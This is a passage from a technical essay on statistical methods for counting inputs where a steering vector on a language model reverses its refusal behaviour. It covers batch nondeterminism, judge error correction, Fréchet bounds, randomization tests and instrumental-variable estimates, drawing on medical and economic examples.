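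In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared the top-ranked token of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at 32,640 positions when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 320 positions in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, at 45 in float16, which rounds less coarsely, and at none in 32-bit arithmetic. In a separate float16 run, every change occurred where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Even a change at one position in a hundred matters in long answers, and on school mathematics problems, 53.8% of whole replies differed somewhere between the two batch sizes.

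Running the unsteered model twice to check repeatability can miss all of this. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same texts alone a second time, nothing changed, because the additions happened in the same order. The control must therefore vary batch size as much as the steered-unsteered comparison does. A clean control at one text length also does not guarantee a clean one at another. In bfloat16, the results at 512 tokens were identical at every batch size they tried, but at 384 tokens they were identical only for the batch of 32.

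The simplest precaution is to run every request alone, with and without the vector. Another is to use software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch. SGLang, a program for serving models, has a mode that does this. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% in that mode. Either precaution makes the count of defiers exact for that set-up. But if the deployed server handles batches of varying size, a request near a tie may be refused in one batch and answered in another. Its probability of refusal is then between 0 and 1 even at temperature zero, and the developer has to estimate p₀ and p₁ over batch sizes as well as seeds.

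Rounding also limits the precision of probabilities computed from logits. In bfloat16, batching changed the gap between the top two logits by at most 0.375 at 99.9% of positions. A change of 0.375 would turn a probability of 0.50 into 0.59. A developer who finds that an input's score fell by 0.1 under steering should repeat the measurement in 32-bit arithmetic before calling the input a defier.

### When the judge makes mistakes

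Suppose 1,000 requests contain 500 always-takers, 300 never-takers, 200 compliers and no defiers. The outputs do not vary, and the judge mislabels each output 2% of the time, independently.

| True type | Mistake that makes it look like a defier | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Always-taker | Misses the behaviour in the steered output only | 500 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 9.8 |
| Never-taker | Sees the behaviour in the unsteered output only | 300 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 5.9 |
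| Complier | Wrong about both outputs | 200 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.1 |

The developer would see about 16 defiers where there are none. The same grading errors barely affect the average effect, which falls from 20 points to 19.2, because they create false compliers at almost the same rate as false defiers. So a judge accurate enough to measure averages may be far too inaccurate to count rare reversals.

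If the developer knows the judge's error rates, they can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 by Rogan and Gladen. Let q₁ be the judge's sensitivity, the share of outputs with the behaviour that it labels correctly, and q₀ its specificity, the share without the behaviour that it labels correctly. Then

true rate = (judged rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

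They extend this to any number of categories by inverting the table that gives the probability of each label for each true category. For the four types of input, with independent mistakes at the same rate e, the inversion gives

defiers = [(1 − e)² × D − e(1 − e) × (A + N) + e² × C] / (1 − 2e)²

where D, A, N and C are the judged numbers of defiers, always-takers, never-takers and compliers. In the example these are about 15.8, 484.2, 292.2 and 207.8, and with e = 0.02 the corrected count is zero.

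The corrected count is very sensitive to the error rate e. An assumed error rate of 1% gives a corrected count of 8, while 3% gives about −9. Measuring e precisely enough takes many human-labelled outputs, since a judge that makes 10 mistakes on 500 of them could have a true error rate anywhere from about 1% to 3.6%. Testing more requests does not remove this uncertainty. Lee and colleagues point out that once the test set is very large, the remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the human-labelled sample.

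It is also doubtful that the judge's errors on the two outputs are independent. A judge that misreads an unusual request may misread both outputs in the same way. An always-taker then looks like a never-taker, and no false defier is created. To avoid assuming independence, the developer can have people label both outputs of each pair and estimate the full four-by-four table of errors. But that requires enough labelled examples of every type, including real defiers, which may be hard to find.

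### When steering changes the judge's error rate

Steered text may be harder to judge. When Lu and colleagues steered a model towards a false answer, it wrote more arguments that were internally consistent but wrong, such as a claim that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet. On controversial questions, the share of sound reasoning fell as they steered the model towards more extreme positions. A judge that relies on how an argument reads could make more mistakes on such replies.

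If the judge's error rate in the example is 2% on unsteered outputs but 5% on steered ones, the expected number of false defiers rises from 16 to 30. A developer who corrects with 2% for both would still report about 16 false defiers. Correcting with the right rate for each condition brings the count to zero.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison worse. On biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers. The judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model in the same formula gave an interval from about −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was more accurate. A different method that relied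 more on human labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap. A steered model is closer to its original than Gemma is to Qwen, so the difference in judge error rates should usually be smaller, but the developer still has to check it by having people label samples of both steered and unsteered outputs.

Estimating p₀ and p₁ from repeated runs is less vulnerable to judge errors than counting wrong-way pairs. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for a request's steered and unsteered replies, then

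judged p₀ − judged p₁ = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × (p₀ − p₁)

For any judge better than chance, the factor multiplying the true difference is positive, so grading errors can shrink the difference and can't change its sign. But if the judge's sensitivity, q₁, drops under steering, the judged refusal probability will fall even for a request that steering doesn't affect. For example, if the true refusal probability is 0.6 and specificity is 0.98 in both conditions, and sensitivity drops from 0.98 to 0.90 under steering, the judged refusal probability falls from 0.596 to 0.548. More runs would make this false reversal more statistically significant.

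### Regrading only the wrong-way pairs

Wrong-way pairs are rare, so a developer may have a person reread only those and discard any that were misgraded. This works for disproving monotonicity under greedy decoding, where one confirmed reversal is enough.

Regrading only the defier cell does not work for estimating how many defiers there are, because it can remove pairs from the cell but never add any. It misses real defiers that the judge recorded as something else. If the judge misgrades 2% of answers, it still records about 96 of every 100 defiers correctly, so the loss is small. But if it mistakes 30% of the steered model's harmful answers for refusals because they open with an apology, about 30% of the real defiers will look like always-takers and won't be regraded.

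The FDA warns against the same practice, called discrepant resolution, in its guidance on diagnostic tests. In its example, a new test and an older one disagree on 9 of 220 people. They agree on the other 211, but both are wrong about 7 of them. Retesting only the 9 would miss those 7 errors. The FDA adds that even settling the disagreements by coin flip would make the two tests seem to agree more often. Similarly, a second reader who rejected half of the wrong-way pairs at random would make a steering vector look safer.

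The FDA's remedy is to also recheck some of the cases in which the two tests agree, using a reliable standard. Suppose the judge finds 16 wrong-way pairs among 1,000 and people confirm 10 of them. They also reread a random 100 of the other 984 pairs and find one defier that the judge missed. Scaling up gives an estimate of about 10 missed defiers among the 984, for a total of about 20. The estimate of missed defiers is very uncertain, because one defier in a sample of 100 is compatible with anything from almost none to about 54 among the 984. If the judge mainly errs by mistaking steered answers for refusals, rereading more of the pairs it recorded as always-takers would narrow the range fastest.

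## Bounds when each input is seen under only one condition

Every test so far requires running the same input with and without steering, which is impossible for some outcomes. Whether a chatbot gives harmful instructions by the end of a conversation depends on how the user rephrases the request after each refusal, and the user can't start over without remembering the first conversation. An agent that deletes a file or emails a supplier changes its environment, so the developer can't repeat the run from the same starting point without restoring a saved copy of the whole environment. In a live A/B test, a service steers a random part of its traffic and compares the results. If the outcome is whether a customer comes back next month, the developer can replay the customer's stored prompts but can't observe what the customer would have decided under the other condition.

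### What randomization determines

Suppose a service steers a random half of the conversations in which a user asks for something harmful. The target behaviour is that the conversation ends without harmful instructions, which happens in 60% of the unsteered conversations and 80% of the steered ones. Because the split is random, the two halves are alike with enough traffic. The unsteered half would therefore also have had a rate of 80% with steering, and the steered half would have had a rate of 60% without it.

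However, the data do not show how a conversation's outcome with steering relates to its outcome without steering. The Fréchet bounds apply to a population just as they do to a single input, and here they put the share of defiers between 0 and 20%. More traffic makes the estimates of both bounds more precise but does not narrow the range between them.

*What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a more extreme case, in which half of a website's users click under the old design and half click under the new one. The change may have affected nobody, or it may have stopped every user who would have clicked from clicking and led all the others to click.

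Predictions about single conversations are equally limited. In *Individual Treatment Effect*, Zhang and Richardson (2025) looked for the narrowest range sure to contain the effect on at least 95% of people, given unlimited data from a randomized trial. If both success rates lie between 5% and 95%, the only valid range runs from −1 to 1, which includes every possible effect. The range can be narrower when a rate is close to 0 or 100%. For example, if 96% of steered conversations end safely, at most 4% can be defiers, leaving only 0 and 1 in the range. For rates in between, Zhang and Richardson mention a crossover study as a source of extra information. In a crossover study, each person receives both treatments in turn, as each input does in a paired run.

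### Splitting the inputs into groups

The developer usually has some information about each conversation from before steering could affect it, such as its language or opening message. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the success rates without and with steering in a group of conversations that share such features. Kallus applies the Fréchet bounds within each group and averages over the groups:

smallest share of defiers = average of max(0, μ₀ − μ₁)

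largest share of defiers = average of min(μ₀, 1 − μ₁)

He also proves that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits the data. Narrowing them requires more information or more assumptions.

Suppose half of the conversations open with a plain request and half with a role-play that disguises it.

| Opening | Safe when unsteered | Safe when steered | Smallest share of defiers | Largest share of defiers |
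|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 98% | 90% | 8% | 10% |
| Role-play | 22% | 70% | 0% | 22% |
| **Both, averaged** | **60%** | **80%** | **4%** | **16%** |

The overall rates are the same as before, but the bounds have narrowed from 0–20% to 4–16%, which rules out monotonicity. Steering makes plain requests end badly more often, so some of those conversations must be defiers. Data of this kind can refute monotonicity only if steering has a negative average effect in at least one group. Otherwise the lower bound is zero, however many defiers the groups contain. The data can confirm monotonicity only if the upper bound is zero, which requires every group to have an unsteered rate of 0% or a steered rate of 100%.

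The service could respond by steering only the role-play conversations. The overall success rate would rise to 84%, and between 0 and 11% of all conversations would be defiers. Because the lower bound would again be zero, no further A/B test with the same two groups could show whether the new policy harms anyone.

Finer groups narrow the true bounds but make them harder to estimate. Suppose steering affects no conversations, and the developer divides the traffic into 100 groups small enough that each estimated effect has a standard error of 5 points. About half of the estimates will be negative by chance, and putting them into the formula gives a lower bound of about 2% when the correct bound is zero. Kallus developed an estimation method with confidence intervals for this problem. Its bounds remain valid, though wider, when most of the models that predict the success rates are wrong. The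 groups must also be defined by features that steering cannot change. Conversation length is unsuitable because steering may affect how long users persist.

### When the interval closes

Kallus proves that the data determine the exact share of defiers only if, in almost every group, the outcome does not vary in at least one of the two conditions. To see why one condition is enough, suppose some feature of the opening message showed exactly which conversations would end safely without steering, and these were 60% of the total. If 90% of them end safely when steered, the other 10% must be defiers, because they would have ended safely without steering. That is 6% of all conversations. None of the remaining 40% would have ended safely without steering, so none can be defiers, and the lower and upper bounds are both 6%.

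A paired test provides this feature. Under greedy decoding, the developer can run the unsteered model on an input and treat the outcome as a fact about the input that existed before steering. The A/B test then adds only the steered result.

When a full paired test is not possible, the service can still run part of one. While it handles a conversation in one condition, it can also generate the other condition's first reply and store it without showing it to the user. Whether the unsteered model refuses the opening message is probably a better predictor of how the conversation would have ended than language or topic, though it does not determine the ending. Grouping conversations by whether the unsteered model refuses should therefore narrow the bounds.

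If the model samples its outputs, the interval for wrong-way pairs does not narrow to a single value even when the developer knows everything about the input, because the outcome still varies in both conditions. The lower bound is then more useful than the upper bound. With one group per input, the lower bound equals the average of p₀ − p₁ over all inputs, with any input where the probability rises counted as zero, so it is above zero exactly when there are input-level defiers.

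### Limits on the correlation between outcomes

The upper Fréchet bound describes an odd situation. For 20% of the conversations to be defiers, every steered conversation that ends badly would have to be one that would have ended safely without steering. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, rule out such extremes by assuming limits on ρ, the correlation between a unit's two potential outcomes. Within a group,

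share of defiers = μ₀(1 − μ₁) − ρ × √[μ₀(1 − μ₀)μ₁(1 − μ₁)]

With rates of 60% and 80%, the share of defiers is 0.12 − 0.196ρ. These rates allow ρ to range from −0.41, which gives 20% defiers, to 0.61, which gives none.

The mildest assumption is that ρ is not negative. The share of defiers is then at most μ₀(1 − μ₁), or 12% instead of 20%. If the assumption holds separately for plain requests and role-plays, the bounds narrow from 4–16% to 4–8.2%. Wu and colleagues defend the assumption in medicine on the grounds that a patient's general health affects both outcomes in the same direction. A similar argument works for steering, since the model is more likely to refuse a blatantly harmful request under either condition. But the argument gets weaker as the groups get finer, because the features that define a group may already include the shared causes of the two outcomes.

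An upper limit on ρ has a stranger consequence. If ρ is no more than 0.5, at least 2.2% of the conversations are defiers, although steering helps on average. The threshold below which there must be defiers depends only on the odds ratio, which is the odds of success with steering divided by the odds without it:

threshold = 1 / √(odds ratio)

Wu and colleagues discuss Xigris, a drug for severe sepsis that US regulators approved in 2001 and the manufacturer withdrew in 2011. The drug reduced deaths within 28 days from 31% to 25%. Those rates give an odds ratio of about 1.35 and a threshold of 0.86. If the correlation between surviving with the drug and surviving without it was below that threshold, the drug killed some patients who would otherwise have lived.

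Once the two rates are fixed, ρ and the share of defiers determine each other, so assuming that ρ is below the threshold means assuming that there are defiers. A finding of harm based on that assumption is therefore not evidence from the trial itself. The formula is more useful for showing how the share of defiers changes with the assumed value of ρ.

A developer who measures ρ in a paired laboratory test and applies it to live traffic could get a very inaccurate estimate of the share of defiers. In the earlier table with 15 defiers among 1,000 requests, ρ is 0.73, and it would be 0.79 with the same success rates and no defiers. An error of 0.05 in ρ changes the estimated share of defiers by 1.1 points, almost as much as the 1.5% the developer wants to measure. ρ could easily differ by more than 0.05 between laboratory prompts and live conversations.

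Combining experiments can also add information. *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) shows that several trials together can determine how the two potential outcomes are related, if certain assumptions link the trials. In the paper's medical data, the 95% confidence interval for the share of defiers lies above zero in every trial for one outcome and includes zero in every trial for another.

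A simple example shows how such an assumption can work. Suppose steering reverses the same fraction h of would-be successes in two services, and rescues the same fraction b of would-be failures. The first service goes from 60% to 80%, and the second from 40% to 72%:

0.6(1 − h) + 0.4b = 0.80

0.4(1 − h) + 0.6b = 0.72

The only solution is h = 0.04 and b = 0.56, so 2.4% of the first service's conversations are defiers, as are 1.6% of the second's. But if the second service attracts more skilful attackers, h and b will probably differ between the services, which would make this solution wrong.

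### Counting the assignments that fit the data

Christy and Kowalski try to learn more from a single experiment, without using groups or limiting the correlation. They ask how many defiers there were among the participants, rather than in a wider population. They treat each participant's two outcomes as fixed, so only who received the intervention is random. The likelihood of any proposed mix of types is then the share of possible assignments that would have produced the observed data.

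In the example of the six smokers, two of the three who were offered money quit, as did one of the other three. The doctor could have picked the three to offer money to in 20 equally likely ways.

| Defiers | Proposed group | Assignments that give the data | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 always-takers, 2 compliers, 2 never-takers | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 always-taker, 3 compliers, 1 defier, 1 never-taker | 3 + 3 = 6 | 30% |
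| 2 | 4 compliers, 2 defiers | 6 × 2 = 12 | 60% |

In the group with no defiers, the one unpaid smoker who quit must be an always-taker, so the three paid smokers must include one person of each type, with two candidates for each. In the group with two defiers, the two paid quitters can be any of six pairs from the four compliers, and the third paid smoker can be either defier. In the group with one defier, the always-taker can be paid or unpaid, and each case allows three assignments.

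In general, suppose a group has A always-takers, C compliers, D defiers and N never-takers, and the behaviour appears in s treated and u untreated people. If j of the always-takers are treated, the data require s − j treated compliers and A + D − u − j treated defiers, and never-takers fill the remaining r treated places. The number of assignments is

Σ (A choose j) × (C choose s − j) × (D choose A + D − u − j) × (N choose r), summed over all possible j

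Christy and Kowalski search every possible mix for the one with the highest likelihood. For the six smokers, that mix has two defiers. The evidence for it is slight, since the data are only 1.5 times as likely with two defiers as with none. A group of three always-takers and three never-takers, on whom the money has no effect, would produce the data in 9 of the 20 assignments.

*Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (Chen, Roth and Spiess, 2025) gives a smaller example that shows where the information comes from. Take two people, one treated and one not. If they are an always-taker and a never-taker, exactly one of them will show the behaviour, whoever gets the treatment. If they are a complier and a defier, either both will show it or neither will. The average success rates in each arm are the same for both pairs, but the relationship between the two people's outcomes differs. Anyone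 who could repeat the experiment many times on the same two people would soon know which pair they were, but a real experiment assigns its participants only once.

### Two applications

Christy and Kowalski apply the method to two published experiments. In one, researchers paid pregnant smokers to quit. In the other, people were asked online whether they would donate their organs, and the default was either consent or refusal.

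| | Payment to quit smoking | Opt-out organ donation |
|---|---|---|
| Showed the behaviour with the intervention | 69 of 306 | 50 of 61 |
| Showed it without the intervention | 26 of 306 | 23 of 54 |
| Estimated Fréchet bounds on defiers | 0 to 52 | 0 to 21 |
| Most likely number of defiers | 0 of 612 | 21 of 115 |
| Range in the 95% credible set | 0 to 71 | 0 to 34 |
| Estimate with the smallest expected squared error | 26.9 | 11.1 |

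The credible set is based on a prior that makes every mix of the four types equally likely. It contains the most probable mixes given the data, which together account for 95% of the posterior probability. It can extend beyond the Fréchet bounds in the table because those are calculated as if the estimated success rates were exact.

In the organ donation experiment, the range of 0 to 34 defiers includes every possible number, because only the 11 people who declined under opt-out and the 23 who agreed under opt-in could be defiers. The best mix with 21 defiers fits the data only about 9% better than the best mix with none.

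The last row of the table also suggests that the likelihood adds little to the Fréchet bounds. The estimates in that row minimise the expected squared error instead of picking the single most likely mix, and they are close to the midpoints of the bounds, 26 and 10.5.

Christy and Kowalski write in the abstract of their June 2026 draft that the evidence "is weak, but it exists", and they recommend publishing the credible sets alongside the estimates. They describe their result as a decision about the most likely mix, not a test of monotonicity. A 2020 draft by Kowalski alone went further and offered a test. It rejected the hypothesis of no defiers at the 2.8% level in an invented trial of 100 patients, where the drug appeared to save 40 more people than it killed.

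### Why the likelihood is flat for a population

A developer who steers half of this month's traffic usually wants to know about next month's, and for that question the likelihood adds nothing to the Fréchet bounds. If the conversations are independent draws from a very large population, the distribution of successes in each half depends only on the population's success rate in that condition. Populations with the same two success rates therefore give every possible result with the same probability, however many defiers they contain.

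The six-smoker example was different because the two arms shared a small, fixed set of people. Putting an always-taker in one arm left one fewer for the other, so the two results were linked. In a large population, drawing one always-taker barely changes the chance of drawing another. Christy and Kowalski also consider an intermediate case, in which the six smokers come from a population of 24. The data then have a likelihood of 0.0548 if the population consists of 16 compliers and 8 defiers, and 0.0374 if it has eight each of always-takers, compliers and never-takers. The advantage of the explanation with defiers shrinks as the population grows, and disappears in the limit.

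### The case against the likelihood

Chen and colleagues argue that the method reveals very little even about the people in the experiment. They confirm that the mix of types is identified in the technical sense, since different mixes give different probabilities for the data. But in a large experiment, the part of the mix that the success rates don't determine affects only the correlation between the results of the two arms, and the experiment provides a single draw of those results, which is too little to learn much about their correlation.

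Christy and Kowalski's result about the most likely mix matters most for steering, where samples are large. As the number of participants grows, the estimated share of defiers settles at one end of the Fréchet bounds. It settles at the lower end if both success rates are on the same side of 50%, and at the upper end if they are on opposite sides. If a vector raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, the estimate would be no defiers, but if it raised the rate from 45% to 65%, the estimate would be 35%, whatever the true numbers were. In Christy and Kowalski's own example, if 36% of the smokers had quit without payment instead of 8%, and the average effect had stayed the same, the estimate would have jumped from no defiers to 36%.

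Tests of monotonicity do no better. Chen and colleagues say monotonicity holds when a group lacks compliers, defiers or both, and they consider every test that raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Such a test can be designed to detect one particular mix of compliers and defiers, but it will then usually miss similar mixes. With 30 people, half of them treated, the best test for detecting a mix of 18 defiers and 12 compliers does so 31% of the time, but it never detects a mix of 17 defiers and 13 compliers. No test detects a violation more than 12.6% of the time when averaged over mixes similar to any chosen one. With 100 people, including at least five defiers and five compliers, the limit is 5.06%, barely above the 5% false alarm rate, and it falls further with larger samples.

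Chen and colleagues also construct starting beliefs under which no data could change how sure someone is of monotonicity. Christy and Kowalski reply that such beliefs are very rare and rather strange. For six people, the beliefs that Chen and colleagues construct rule out all but 7 of the 84 possible mixes in advance. The reply is a fair answer to that one result, because it shows that almost everybody would learn something from the experiment. It does not show that they would learn much, and it does not affect the results about tests and large samples. A developer should not use the most likely mix as evidence that a vector has no defiers.

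### Testing the hypothesis that steering harms nothing

The hypothesis that there are no defiers implies that the average effect is not negative, which makes it easier to test than monotonicity in Chen and colleagues' sense. Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021) show in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* that a standard method, Fisher's randomization test, works for the no-defiers hypothesis.

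Suppose a service steers 100 of 200 conversations, chosen at random, and 45 of them end safely, compared with 60 of the unsteered ones. The null hypothesis is that steering had no effect on any conversation. If so, the same 105 conversations would have ended safely whichever 100 the service had steered. If we reshuffle the labels "steered" and "unsteered" many times, the steered group contains 45 or fewer of the 105 in about 2.4% of the shuffles, which is the p-value. This calculation requires no assumption about where the conversations came from.

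Caughey and colleagues prove that this test's p-value is also valid for a much broader hypothesis, that steering harms no conversation, however much it helps others. This answers the objection for which statisticians have often dismissed the test, that hardly anyone believes a treatment has exactly zero effect on everyone. Any conversation that steering helps can only raise the number of safe endings in the steered group, which makes a count as low as 45 even less likely. Rejecting the broader hypothesis therefore means that at least one of the 200 conversations was a defier. The same reasoning makes the test work for sampled outputs, where a rejection means that at least one input was an input-level defier.

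With a yes-or-no outcome, the test, like the lower Fréchet bound, can detect defiers only if the steered group did worse. If steering raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, the test would not reject, even if a fifth of the conversations were defiers. To detect any, the developer would have to apply the test to the plain requests alone, where steering lowered the rate.

When outcomes are measured on a scale, it is also possible to bound how many people have an effect above a given size. Caughey and colleagues reanalyse a study of chromosome damage in people exposed to benzene, an industrial chemical, by matching 20 exposed subjects with 20 similar unexposed ones and treating exposure within the matched sample as random. They conclude with 90% confidence that benzene harms at least 15 of the 40, and that at least 9 of them suffer an effect of 5 or more on the study's scale. They get these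 numbers by testing hypotheses of the form "at most k people have an effect larger than c" and keeping those they cannot reject. The 90% confidence level applies to all the resulting statements jointly, without a correction for multiple testing. For rare but severe effects, they recommend Stephenson's statistic, which gives extra weight to the largest values.

Ratings on a scale can also reveal harm when the average improves. Suppose a judge rates the harmfulness of each conversation from 0 to 10, and steering lowers the average rating from 3.0 to 2.2. If steering never made a conversation more harmful, the share rated 8 or above could not rise. If that share rises from 1% to 3%, steering must have made at least 2% of the conversations more harmful. Kallus extends the sharp bounds to outcomes on a scale by finding the cut-off with the largest such difference. With a small sample, the developer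 should fix the cut-off beforehand. The bound also requires the judge's errors at the top of the scale to be equally common in both conditions.

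## Estimates that allow for defiers when steering acts through an intermediate behaviour

Developers sometimes steer one behaviour to change another. A service might make its chatbot refuse more harmful opening messages, hoping that more conversations will end without harmful instructions. The developer then needs to know how much a refusal helps when it happens. Comparing refused conversations with answered ones won't show this, because the model mostly refuses blatant requests, and the people who send those may differ from others in how persistent they are.

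Economists address the problem with an *instrument*, something randomly assigned that changes the intermediate behaviour. Steering a random half of the conversations could serve as one. Let D be 1 if the model refuses the opening message, and let Y be 1 if the conversation ends safely. The four types now describe how D responds to steering, as in medical trials, and Y is a separate outcome. A defier is a conversation in which the model refuses the opening message only when unsteered.

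### The ratio and how defiers distort it

Assume for now that steering affects the ending only by changing whether the model refuses. It then makes no difference to always-takers or never-takers. Let c be the share of compliers and τc the average effect of a refusal on them, and let d and τd be the same for defiers. Compliers gain a refusal and defiers lose one, so

change in safe endings = cτc − dτd

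change in refusals = c − d

Dividing the first by the second gives the instrumental-variable ratio:

ratio = (cτc − dτd) / (c − d)

With no defiers, this is simply τc. With defiers, it can have the wrong sign even when refusals help both groups, as de Chaisemartin (2017), in *Tolerating defiance?*, points out. Suppose 30% of conversations are compliers, for whom a refusal raises the chance of a safe ending by 10 points, and 20% are defiers, for whom it raises the chance by 30 points. The ratio is

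(0.30 × 0.10 − 0.20 × 0.30) / (0.30 − 0.20) = −0.03 / 0.10 = −0.30

A developer who assumed monotonicity would conclude that refusing makes a safe ending 30 points less likely.

The ratio is far off because it weights the complier effect by 3 and the defier effect by −2. These weights depend on the size of d relative to c − d. If 11% were compliers and 1% were defiers, the change in refusals would still be 10 points, but the weights would be 1.1 and −0.1. The ratio would then be 0.08, close to the true complier effect of 0.10.

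Even a small share of defiers can give the estimate the wrong sign when steering barely changes the final outcome. Suppose safe endings rise by 2 points and 3% of conversations are defiers whose users always react badly to a refusal. Steering removes those refusals, which adds 3 points, so safe endings among compliers must have fallen by an amount equal to 1 point overall. The ratio is positive even though refusing makes safe endings less common among compliers. Zhu (2021), in *Phase transition of the monotonicity assumption in learning local average treatment effects*, finds that even a small defier share can reverse the sign of the complier effect, and that researchers usually can't tell from the data whether it has. The exception is when nearly all the non-compliance runs one way, for example when the unsteered model almost never refuses.

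### Assumptions weaker than monotonicity

In place of monotonicity, de Chaisemartin proposes a *compliers–defiers condition*. It requires a subgroup of compliers that is as large as the group of defiers and has the same average effect. If there is one, let τv be the average effect on the remaining compliers. Then

cτc = (c − d)τv + dτd

and substituting this into the ratio leaves τv. The defiers and their matching compliers cancel out, and the ratio is the effect on the compliers left over.

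In the example, the matching subgroup would be 20% of all conversations, with an average effect of 0.30. It would contribute 0.06, but the total for all compliers is only 0.03, so the remaining 10% of conversations must contribute −0.03, an average of −0.30. The ratio of −0.30 could therefore be a correct estimate for a third of the compliers, perhaps people whom a refusal provokes into trying harder. But if refusing never makes a conversation end worse, the matching subgroup can't exist, and −0.30 isn't the average effect for any group of conversations.

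The condition is abstract, but some simpler ones imply it. With a yes-or-no outcome, it holds if the defier effect has the same sign as the ratio. De Chaisemartin applies this to a study by Maestas, Mullen and Strand, which found that disability insurance reduces employment. In standard theory, insurance can only reduce work, so the defier effect is probably negative too, and the estimate holds for some group of compliers. A developer who is confident that refusals help defiers on average could rely on a positive ratio in the same way. However, the data do not show which compliers the ratio describes, because the remaining compliers and the matching ones are the same type. De Chaisemartin's *Supplement to "Tolerating defiance?"* (2017) adds that the condition, combined with the usual assumptions about the instrument, has a testable implication.

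Sensitivity analysis takes a different approach and asks how bad the defier problem would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Noack (2021), in *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption*, uses two quantities, the share of defiers and the difference δ between the complier and defier effects. In the simplest version,

ratio − δd/(c − d) ≤ τc ≤ ratio + δd/(c − d)

and a positive ratio guarantees a positive complier effect as long as

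δ < ratio × (c − d)/d

Suppose steering raises refusals by 10 points and the ratio is 0.20.

| Share of defiers | Difference in effects at which the sign becomes uncertain |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.4 |
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.1 |

With 2% defiers, the difference between the two effects would have to be very large to change the sign, but with 20% an ordinary difference would be enough. Noack's full method compares whole outcome distributions and gives the narrowest valid bounds.

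Noack and de Chaisemartin both reanalyse a study by Angrist and Evans of how a third child affects mothers' employment. The instrument is whether the first two children are the same sex, which makes a third more likely. Parents who want two boys may be defiers, since they stop after two boys but try again after a boy and a girl. De Chaisemartin thinks the compliers–defiers condition should hold, because parents become compliers or defiers through their preferences about their children's sex, not because of how a third child would affect their work. Noack finds that the sign of the estimate holds only under fairly strong limits on the number of defiers or on how much they differ from compliers. These findings are compatible, since de Chaisemartin is judging which differences are plausible, while Noack calculates which would affect the conclusion.

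That judgement is harder for steering. Compliers and defiers may both be borderline requests, where a small change can alter the outcome in either direction, which would make their effects similar. But a feature that reverses the vector's effect, such as an elaborate role-play, could also be a sign of a determined user. The share of defiers is easier to find for steering, because researchers can measure it with paired runs, whereas econometricians usually have to guess it.

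### Two vectors with different defiers

Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity*, proposes running two experiments that encourage the same behaviour in different ways. People sometimes resist advice because of how someone presents it, so a change of framing can turn some defiers on or off. The first framing must produce at least as many compliers as the second and no more defiers, with a real difference in at least one of the two. The estimate is

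(change in Y under framing 1 − change in Y under framing 2) / (change in D under framing 1 − change in D under framing 2)

and it always lies between the complier and defier effects.

If the effects stay at 0.10 and 0.30 and a second steering vector has 20% compliers and 30% defiers, that vector lowers refusals by 10 points and safe endings by 7. The first vector raised refusals by 10 points and lowered safe endings by 3, so the new estimate is (−0.03 + 0.07) / (0.10 + 0.10), or 0.20, halfway between the two true effects. Simply pooling the experiments would not work, because the changes in refusals cancel and the ratio's denominator would be zero.

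A second vector is easy to build. Braun found that two vectors for the same trait often help different inputs, which suggests that their defiers would differ. But the same finding casts doubt on another assumption Caro-Burnett needs, that each type has the same average effect under both framings. If the vectors reverse different requests, the first vector's defiers may react to refusals differently from the second's. The developer would also need paired runs to check that one vector has both more compliers and fewer defiers.

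### What a second outcome can reveal

An A/B test that records both D and Y can reveal defiers even when refusals rise in every group. Here is an invented example.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, ended safely | 48% | 62% |
| Refused, ended badly | 12% | 8% |
| Answered, ended safely | 10% | 9% |
| Answered, ended badly | 30% | 21% |

Refusals rise from 60% to 70%, which is consistent with there being no defiers, but the share of conversations that are refused and end badly falls by 4 points. Without defiers, that share could not fall, because every conversation with a refusal without steering would also have one when steered, and would end the same way. So if the other assumptions hold, at least 4% of the conversations are defiers.

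Kitagawa (2015), in *A Test for Instrument Validity*, shows that this is the strongest check the data allow. It requires that the estimated distribution of outcomes among compliers is not negative anywhere, and here the estimated share of compliers who are refused and end badly is −4%. A failure means that randomization, monotonicity or the assumption that the instrument acts only through D is wrong, but it does not show which (*Instrument Validity Tests with Causal Forests*). A developer who controls the random split can rule out a failure of randomization. The drop in the table could still have occurred without defiers if steering made refusals more convincing.

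Noack uses the same comparison as a lower bound on the share of defiers. The upper bound is the Fréchet bound from the refusal rates, here 30%. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, no share of defiers can explain the data, so some other assumption must be false.

### Generating both replies before sending one

A developer can often avoid the ratio. When a user sends an opening message, the service can generate a steered and an unsteered reply, record whether each one refuses, and then choose at random which to send. The service therefore knows the conversation's type before the user reads anything. Among conversations in which only the steered reply refuses, the complier effect is the rate of safe endings for users sent the steered reply minus the rate for users sent the unsteered one. The defier effect is the reverse subtraction among conversations in which only the unsteered reply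 refuses.

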